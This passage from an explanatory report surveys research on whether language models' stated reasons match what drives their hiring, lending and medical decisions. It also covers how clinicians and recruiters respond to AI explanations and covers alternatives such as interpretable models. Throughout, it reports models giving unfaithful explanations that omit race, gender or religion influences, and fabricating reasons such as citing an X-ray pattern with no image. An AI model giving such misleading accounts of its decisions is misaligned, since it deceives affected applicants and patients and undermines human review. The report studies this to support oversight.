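This suggests that the models' internal representation of race and gender caused the gaps. The researchers had found the directions in a separate set of invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on résumés that hinted at race only through the applicant's college. The case against the written reasons is still not quite complete, because the researchers edited open models but searched the written reasons of commercial models, whose internal numbers outsiders cannot alter.

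### Searching for unstated influences

Karvonen and Marks had to guess that race and gender might matter. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the guessing. Their software works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests concepts that might affect the decision, such as gender, formal writing or fluency in Spanish.
2. For each concept, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the concept and one that removes or reverses it.
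3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. A statistical test compares how many decisions flip in each direction.
5. Another language model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. If more than 30% of it cites the concept, the software drops the concept from the list of unstated influences.

Suppose, in an invented case, that 70 of 1,336 applicants get an interview only with a woman's name and 30 only with a man's. If gender had no effect, the numbers should be about equal. McNemar's test divides the squared difference by the total:

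(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

Chance alone would produce a value this high less than once in 10,000 tries. The effect is 40 applicants out of 1,336, or 3 percentage points, so detecting it requires many applications. The researchers also made the threshold stricter because they tested many concepts.

They ran the search on seven models and three tasks, using 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions for the hiring task. The table shows the unstated influences in that task in percentage points.

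| Model | Favoured women | Favoured Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

Ranges appear where the software signalled the same trait in several ways, for example by changing first names or pronouns. A model with a dash may still have been biased. It may have cited the trait too often for the influence to count as unstated, or the effect may not have reached significance. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, although the job description didn't mention languages.

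The effects are smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found, partly because every model in this study reasoned before deciding. Still, for an employer that screens 100,000 people, a gap of 4 points could change the outcome for thousands of them. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning left out religion and presented the same level of debt as a decisive obstacle in the first case and an acceptable risk in the second. The rejected applicant could have checked the figures and found nothing wrong.

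To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply certain biases without mentioning them. The software found 85% of these and correctly left out every bias they had told the model to state openly. However, the software can find only biases that the first language model lists, and some of the edited applications may differ in more than the intended trait. It also cannot tell an unfair influence from a legitimate one that the reasoning left out.

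### Models that mention race and gender

Grok 4.1 Fast, made by xAI, mentioned demographics far more often than the other models. In one comparison, it referred to a race-related concept in 67.5% of responses to unaltered applications, while GPT-4.1 did so in 6%. It wrote of one applicant: "Demographics: Shanice (likely underrepresented minority based on name)." In university admissions, it sometimes counted demographic traits in an applicant's favour. Other models could presumably mention race too.

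But an explanation can mention a trait without correctly describing its influence. Grok's explanations of loan decisions mentioned demographic details but described them as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal like this as a mention, so their software would not report the influence as unstated even if the trait had changed the decision. A false denial may be worse for the applicant than no mention of the trait, because it suggests that there is nothing to investigate.

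An employer also can't rely on biased language in a model's reasoning to reveal biased answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in the reasoning with bias in the answers when five open models answered questions about social groups. The two were only loosely related, with correlations mostly below 0.6. Inserting unbiased reasoning made all five models' answers less biased, so the reasoning did have some influence. The study used another language model's judgments as its standard for biased reasoning, and mistakes in those judgments could have weakened the correlations.

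### Which applicants gain

Language models do not always favour women and Black people as they did in these studies. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés contained no names, but most listed languages, hobbies and voluntary work typical of one ethnic group and gender. The models generally favoured résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men. They could identify the applicants' ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. Asking a model to explain its decision did not reliably reduce the disparities and sometimes increased them.

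*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared 29 models across 177 American occupations, using profiles that stated candidates' race, gender and disability. Models further trained to follow human instructions and norms chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than those without disabilities. In earlier experiments, human employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses and Black applicants 32% fewer. The study didn't examine the models' reasons, but its results suggest that tests of stated reasons, which have concentrated on race and gender, should pay more attention to disability, especially since a model can cite an employment gap without mentioning the disability behind it.

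### Medical reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues ran the largest of the clinical tests in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026). They changed clinically meaningful details in exam questions from four medical collections, such as "mild" to "severe", a finding to its absence, or the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the model's reasoning took account of the new detail and whether its answer changed. In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, but Llama 3.1 still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

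In 72.9% of such edits, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. Xu and colleagues conclude that the visible reasoning is largely decorative. Two of their other tests support this conclusion, since neither damaging the reasoning nor leaving it out made the models less accurate.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change their answers. The 72.9% figure depends on whether the reasoning mentioned the new detail, and sound reasoning can leave out a patient's age if it doesn't matter. In the mountain sickness example, however, the reasoning misdescribed the question. The overall figure includes both harmless omissions and errors of this kind.

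The figure also varied between models, from 68% to 96% for nine of the eleven whose reasoning the researchers could read. Meditron-7B had the lowest figure, 26%, but answered only 24% of the questions correctly, so responding to edits is not enough to make a model trustworthy. Most of the models were small. The researchers could not read the reasoning of the three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and could only observe that their answers reacted similarly.

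Another clinical study found that much of the reasoning has little effect on the prediction. Afolabi and colleagues (2026), whose study is described in the review of medical tests mentioned above, removed parts of the chain of thought and checked how the predictions changed. Only about 10% of the steps mattered individually, and removing a step improved the prediction about as often as it made it worse. But as with overlapping symptoms, a step can look useless because another one repeats its content.

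*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 questions from American medical licensing exams and found that correct answers often came with less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. This fits Lanham and colleagues' results for easy questions. When a model can answer a question without reasoning, its answer depends little on the reasoning it writes. A hospital therefore can't treat good exam results as evidence that a model's explanations are faithful.

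More recent models have given reasons for findings they could not have seen. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about medical images without attaching any. The models often named a disease anyway, and which disease they named depended on the patient's stated age, race and sex. Asked about a chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black woman, Claude diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, "based on demographics and classic pattern." Claude openly stated the influence of demographics, and that part of its reason appears to be accurate, but the part about a classic pattern must be false because there was no X-ray.

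In some responses, the text included a warning that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still listed a disease. A hospital system that copied only that field into a patient's record would lose the warning.

### Evidence that stated reasons are informative

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which found that explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour, gives the best evidence on the other side. A model might say, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then receives a real record that differs from the first in at most two facts, and predicts what the first model will say about it. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

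gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the gain is 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, employment and other fields. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains between 11% and 37%.

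The researchers also tried explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, to check whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor as much. These helped less than the model's own, even when the other model was more capable. A model's explanation seems to contain some information about how that particular model decides, which is more than one might expect from the studies of omissions.

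The study also found little sign that misleading explanations mostly conceal bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were no more likely to mislead if the two cases differed in sex, race or age. They were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the cases differed in education, and 1.25 times as likely if they differed in occupation. The models apparently had more trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task.

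These findings are consistent with the hiring studies. If gender changes 4 decisions in 100, an explanation that never mentions gender can still help someone predict the other 96. Averages reveal little about an influence that is rare but decisive for the people it affects. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* itself includes an example in which GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, in which case four men would die, and intervening, in which case four women would die instead. It did nothing, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the genders were reversed, it intervened.

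The predictors in this study were also language models, and it is less clear how much the explanations would help people. Rastogi cites one study in which people who relied on models' explanations often made wrong predictions, and a later study that reached a different conclusion.

### Current models and systems in use

The evidence on the newest models is thin. The two hiring studies that examined stated reasons used models released in 2025 or earlier, and the clinical results for more recent models concern missing images, not ordinary diagnoses. Training a model to reason at length does not seem to solve the problem by itself. Arcuschin and colleagues used loan applications to compare QwQ-32B with a similar model that lacked this training. The two had the same number of unstated biases and mentioned the tested concepts almost equally often. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude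 Sonnet 4.5, quoted in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." The company may have developed some since. There are methods of training or prompting models to give more faithful reasons, but they need the same kinds of test.

None of these studies shows how often the systems that employers and hospitals use give incomplete reasons. Claude 4 Sonnet mentioned race or gender in none of 63 reversed decisions, which suggests that it would rarely have mentioned them under the same instructions. But Karvonen and Marks looked for reasons only where they had already found a gap, and all their résumés came from one field. Changing a few lines of the instructions could also make the gaps appear or vanish. A commercial screening product has its own instructions, may combine a language model with other software, and may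 write its rejection letters from a template. An employer could learn how often its system gives incomplete reasons only by running that system on altered versions of real applications.

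## How clinicians and recruiters respond to explanations

Many of the laws described earlier rely on a person to correct the software. The FDA leaves some programs unregulated because a clinician can review the basis for their recommendations, Colorado offers some rejected applicants a human reviewer, and California lets only a qualified professional refuse care. These safeguards work only if that person notices bad advice and rejects it. Researchers test this by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong. To measure an explanation's effect, they must also give some people the same advice without one.

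### Biased advice about patients

Jabbour and colleagues made that comparison in a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. They then judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

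The first two cases came without AI advice, to measure the clinicians' accuracy on their own. In the next six, a model rated the likelihood of each disease, and in the last case, a hypothetical colleague gave an opinion. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

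Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist reports how far the advice changed that figure, in percentage points:

| Model | Rating alone | Rating with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased ratings reduced accuracy to about 62%, and the heat maps raised it only to about 64%. Most of the harm from the biased ratings came from clinicians diagnosing a disease the patient did not have.

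The heat maps failed even though they showed the fault. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice. But a clinician had to realise that low bone density is a sign of age, that the model was therefore using age, and that age alone is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Even then, she would have learned only to ignore the model's rating, and would still have had to make the diagnosis herself.

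The participants answered a web survey and were younger than clinicians in general. Radiologists, who did not take part, might have understood the maps better. Still, explaining a bad model faithfully was not enough to protect patients from it.

Heat maps may also add little when a model's advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map added, but the second gain was not statistically significant.

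### What experience protects against

Bad advice can mislead even senior reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment measured reliance on advice and did not test explanations.

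Reviewers also need to know the right answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), researchers gave physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without AI advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment in only 47.1% of 225 decisions. In such cases, a reviewer who rightly distrusts the software may still choose the wrong treatment.

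### Explanations written by language models

A language model can give its reasons in sentences that a doctor can check one by one against the scan. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether this helps. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and three groups received advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

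| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Followed the model when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

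Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain, and that gain was significantly larger than the gain from a diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors.

Their figures give that conclusion only weak support. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. They also followed correct diagnoses as readily when the reasoning contained errors (94%) as when it was sound (91%), which suggests that few were using the reasoning to check the diagnosis. Some of the improvement probably came from better advice, since the model got one more case right when it reasoned step by step. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which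 the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They point out that this excludes cases in which the advice may have mattered most. The rates of following wrong advice are also uncertain, because the model was wrong in only four to seven cases per format.

The evidence against lists of diagnoses is more striking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors see a list of five as complete and stop looking for a sixth. Doctors normally consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but a model's list may lead them to stop their search too early.

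Doctors can look up citations, so these might seem safer than reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. The researchers then looked at the questions on which a physician and the model had disagreed.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
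|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept her own answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians were more willing to follow the model when its answer had a supporting citation, whether the answer was right or wrong. The comparison groups answers by whether they had a citation, so the questions in the two groups may also differ in other ways. But physicians rejected fewer of the wrong answers when there was a citation, and one would expect them to reject more if citations had prompted them to check.

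Doctors trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali et al., 2025) describes a planned trial to measure how uncritically physicians accept ChatGPT's output. NEJM Clinician summarises what appears to be the same trial, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

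*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. It also describes two randomised trials in which physicians who worked with a model did better than physicians without one, but not clearly better than the model alone. Adding a human reviewer may therefore improve accuracy less than the laws assume.

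### Racially biased hiring recommendations

For hiring, the closest evidence comes from *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), which asked 528 people recruited online in the United States to screen candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and showed who was not paying attention. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

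Participants first chose without AI and then saw simulated AI recommendations. Some recommendations favoured neither group, some had a moderate bias copied from real language models or the same bias in the opposite direction, and some recommended only one group. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
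|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations, and when it was extremely biased, they resisted slightly. Doubting the advice gave them limited protection against the bias. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who called its recommendations poor became about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates.

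These results concern reliance on advice, not the effect of explanations. Participants saw a green tick or a red cross beside each candidate. Their instructions said reasons might also appear, but Wilson and colleagues report no comparison between recommendations with and without reasons.

The design also gave participants little reason to reject the AI's advice. The four candidates were equally good and time was short, so a participant could reasonably use the AI to break the tie without choosing weaker people. A recruiter might resist more if the AI preferred someone clearly worse. Few participants were professional recruiters, although the researchers found no sign that hiring experience changed the results.

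A biased recommendation is hardest to notice when candidates are equally qualified, because each choice looks defensible and the pattern appears only across many decisions. A reviewer who considers one rejected application at a time, as Colorado's law envisages, would not see that pattern. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop therefore fall short. Such review is common. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

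Under European law, a score can itself count as an automated decision if the employer "draws strongly" on it. Participants in the experiment were free to ignore the AI, yet their choices matched its bias almost exactly. An employer whose recruiters behaved this way would struggle to show that they decided independently.

One remedy tested in the study was to have some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and social status before screening. The university's release says that bias dropped by 13% as a result. That figure deserves caution because, although the paper found an overall interaction between task order and job status, none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

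### When explanations helped

Some studies have found that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also associates excessive reliance with time pressure and with explanations that seem very reassuring. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a study by Wysocki and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced staff and helped clinicians make sense of ambiguous cases, but took extra effort and risked confirming clinicians' existing beliefs.

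Part of the difference may come from how hard the advice is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations were more valuable on difficult tasks, presumably because checking an explanation instead of redoing the task then saves more work. On this account, an explanation helps if the reader can check it quickly and knows enough to do so. A recruiter can check "no project management since 2021" against the CV, but she can't check a SHAP value of −30 that way. The Jabbour heat maps were hard to interpret, although they were easy to see.

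Readers must also bother to check, and the study of citations suggests they often do not. An employer or hospital could ask the reviewer to record her own judgment before she sees the software's, which would at least show how often the advice changes her mind.

Checking an explanation also cannot show whether it is faithful. If a model rejected a man because of his gender but the explanation cited a real gap in his experience, a recruiter who looked at his CV would find the gap and approve the rejection. An unfaithful explanation can also help a doctor if it draws her attention to a real abnormality. Better decisions in these trials are therefore not evidence that the explanations were faithful, and human review is more likely to catch factual mistakes than hidden discrimination.

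### What patients and applicants gain

People affected by a decision use explanations differently from clinicians, so results from clinicians do not apply to them. The review of medical imaging describes a study that randomly assigned 118 non-experts to one of three kinds of explanation. Those given counterfactuals had better understanding, and more trust and satisfaction, than those given LIME or a heat map method called LRP. This supports Wachter and colleagues' expectation that lay people would find counterfactuals easier to follow, but it does not show that people can act on them.

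More trust is also a doubtful benefit, because people can become more confident without understanding more, as some participants in Schmude and colleagues' interviews did. An employer that sent plausible but unfaithful explanations might receive fewer complaints and conclude that applicants were satisfied.

People may even comply with a request because they hear something that sounds like a reason. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. For a small request, 60% agreed when the person gave no reason, and 93% agreed when the person added only that they had to make copies. For a larger request, the empty reason made no difference. Applicants and patients may be harder to placate, because losing a job or a treatment matters far more than waiting for a photocopier.

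A better test for a right to explanation would give people both correct and incorrect decisions about themselves and record which ones they contest. A good explanation should lead them to challenge more of the incorrect decisions without challenging more of the correct ones. An explanation that only made them accept every decision more readily could do harm. For example, Medicare Advantage patients win most of the appeals they bring, so a reassuring letter that persuaded them not to appeal could deprive many of them of care they were entitled to.

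## Checking explanations, or replacing them

Recruiters and clinicians often cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to how the model made its decision or merely plausible, so someone else has to check it, or people need another kind of protection. Deployers could use models simple enough to read, re-run decisions to test the stated reasons, or change language models so that the reasons they give are more faithful. Lawmakers could also rely less on individual explanations and require deployers to prove that a system works or to offer people a new decision.

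### Using a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should build interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model in every case. If it did, it could replace the model.
2. Readers do not know in which cases it is wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten.
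3. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so it cannot misdescribe itself.
4. When the data consist of meaningful facts, interpretable models are usually about as accurate.
5. So deployers seldom have a good reason to use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision.

Her first premise fits approximations such as LIME's formula better than it fits counterfactuals. A counterfactual such as "You would have passed with the required skill" can be entirely true of one applicant without being a substitute for the model, although it leaves out a lot.

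Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant could find a mistake in his age or criminal record much more easily than a mistake somewhere among 130 answers.

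A computer finds such a list by minimising:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But another model, which produced readable rules from the project's data, learned a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

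The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often sought care sooner. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have denied them the treatment that made the risk low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they did not know what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate.

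Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible model that people can still read:

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how many points one fact, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point, which would raise a 10% risk to about 23%.

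The graph for asthma showed a reduction in risk, which the researchers could remove by setting the graph's points to zero. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. The original project's team had not noticed these two patterns.

Nothing in the model marked these patterns as mistakes. Somebody had to know that asthma is dangerous and ask why the graph suggested otherwise. A medical team can examine the pneumonia model's 56 graphs, but a model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict hospital readmissions has more than 4,000 terms. For that model they looked mainly at the terms that mattered most for individual patients, so they could miss a rare fault. They also warn against treating the graphs as evidence of cause and effect, because the graphs can change when someone adds a related variable to the model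 or removes one.

### Whether readable models are accurate enough

Several studies have compared models of this kind with opaque ones. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Study | Data | Readable model | Best opaque model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
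| Caruana and colleagues | Pneumonia deaths | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Caruana and colleagues | Hospital readmissions | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Heart attacks reported in a health survey | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| *Complexity-Budgeted* | Average of 40 datasets | 0.919 | 0.917 |

The pneumonia comparison leaves out neural networks, which the earlier project had found about 0.02 better than logistic regression, while the newer readable model was 0.014 better. The heart attack figures come from *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten models on 442,067 Americans. The averages come from *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026). That paper's own, more compact models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower out of 100, so making a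 model shorter can still reduce its accuracy somewhat.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tested post-hoc methods on the readable model, because they knew exactly which facts most influenced its predictions overall. About six of the ten facts that LIME ranked as most important were on the true top-ten list, an overlap of 0.45 (facts on both lists divided by facts on either).

Newer opaque models may be starting to outperform readable ones. *TabAbax* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, ranks 41 methods on 98 classification datasets. Tabular foundation models, which are networks trained on many earlier tables, take the top places. The best won 81% of its comparisons with other methods, while the best linear model won 29%. But the ranking counts a narrow win as much as a large one, and it includes no model of Caruana's type. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' test, the best foundation model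 led the readable one by only 0.001 and took 1,154 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the readable one took 0.1 seconds.

An employer that scores applicants from a table of qualifications therefore has little excuse not to try a readable model, though building one may take more effort. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

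These comparisons use data in tables, so they do not show that a readable model could replace a neural network that processes scans. A single pixel has no meaning that a graph could show. Rudin suggests models that compare new cases with past ones, so a radiologist might see that part of a scan resembles part of an earlier one. But if a neural network measures the resemblance, the radiologist still does not know what that measurement is based on.

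Free text is easier to convert. The readmission data included summaries of doctors' notes. Similarly, an employer could have a language model extract years of experience from a CV, then have a readable model score them. The extraction would be opaque, but an applicant could check the extracted facts against her CV. The score would not reflect anything the chosen facts leave out, such as the quality of the work she describes.

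Rudin proposes two rules for lawmakers. The first would forbid opaque models for certain decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely be used. That would be hard to prove, since someone could still build such a model later. Rudin's second, weaker rule would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital or regulator could then at least see how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds. Companies that sell secret models would resist either rule, and Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that anyone can then use.

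A readable model helps people correct an error, reapply or show that a rule is discriminatory, but it does not justify the rule. Readability also does not guarantee understanding. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of policy decisions that found interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. A rejected applicant would still need someone to summarize the graphs in a few sentences, and that summary could be selective.

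### Re-running the decision

A deployer that keeps an opaque model can test the reasons given for its decisions. In an invented example, an employer tells an applicant that she lacked recent project management experience. An examiner runs her application through the language model 100 times, because its answers vary, and then runs altered versions.

| Version of the application | Interviews in 100 runs |
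|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 |
| Recent project management added | 15 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 14 |
| Employment gap removed | 61 |

The difference between 12 and 15 could easily be chance, so the stated reason apparently had little effect. The gap, which the employer never mentioned, had a large effect. Testing only the stated reason would have shown that the explanation was unsound, but not what it left out.

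An outsider could repeat this only if the deployer had kept:

- the application exactly as the model received it, after any software had converted or summarised the CV
- the model itself, or guaranteed access to the same version
- the full instructions and the settings that control random variation
- the cut-off and any other rules applied to the output, and the competing applications if the system ranked them
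- the original output, the explanation sent, and what the recruiter saw and did

The instructions matter because Karvonen and Marks found, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, that the gap between groups changed with the wording of the warning against discrimination, reaching 15 percentage points in some combinations. Colorado's record-keeping duty may supply a version number, but that alone would not let anyone run the model. If an employer rents a language model, the developer would also have to keep old versions available.

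Instead of publishing all this, the deployer could let an independent examiner run the system and send the applicant the results, which would protect trade secrets and other applicants' data. As Bordt and colleagues argue, the examiner should choose the changes. Storage and expert time would probably cost more than the runs.

A re-run can find only the influences that someone thinks to test. Changing a name may not reveal that a model infers race from a college, and when two facts overlap, changing only one can hide its influence. Medical records are easy to edit, but nobody can remove the irregular edge of a spot from a scan without changing anything else. A re-run also tests only the software, not the recruiter who made the final decision.

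Re-running the model with a fact changed still gives an applicant who suspects discrimination the most direct evidence available. It can also show her what to change before she reapplies. A re-run can show a patient whether a fact affected the output, but she needs a doctor to say whether it should have. A re-run does not justify the deployer's choice of criteria in either field.

### Making language models more faithful

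Luo and colleagues change the decision to fit the explanation. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask the model for an answer and its reasons.
2. Have a second model list the facts in the question and identify those that the reasons do not credit.
3. Delete those facts from the question.
4. Ask the first model again, without showing it the original question, and use the new answer and reasons.

In the nursing example, the explanation doesn't list gender as a reason, so the second model would delete gender and the first model would choose again without it. An employer would not have to guess in advance that gender mattered.

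The method worked very well when the researchers added a misleading hint to the questions. The correlation between real and stated influences rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B, both small open models. Results were weaker on 100 questions designed to elicit social bias. The last column shows results with a second technique added, in which the model splits the question into parts and answers each separately.

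| Model | Untreated | Removal | Removal and separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The margins of error overlap. For Qwen3.5-27B, removal halved the number of strong influences that the reasons left out, from 12 to 6. It did not reduce the number for Qwen3.5-9B, which gave different facts as its reasons each time the researchers asked. Removal also does not address stated reasons that had no influence, and it fails if the second model overlooks a fact.

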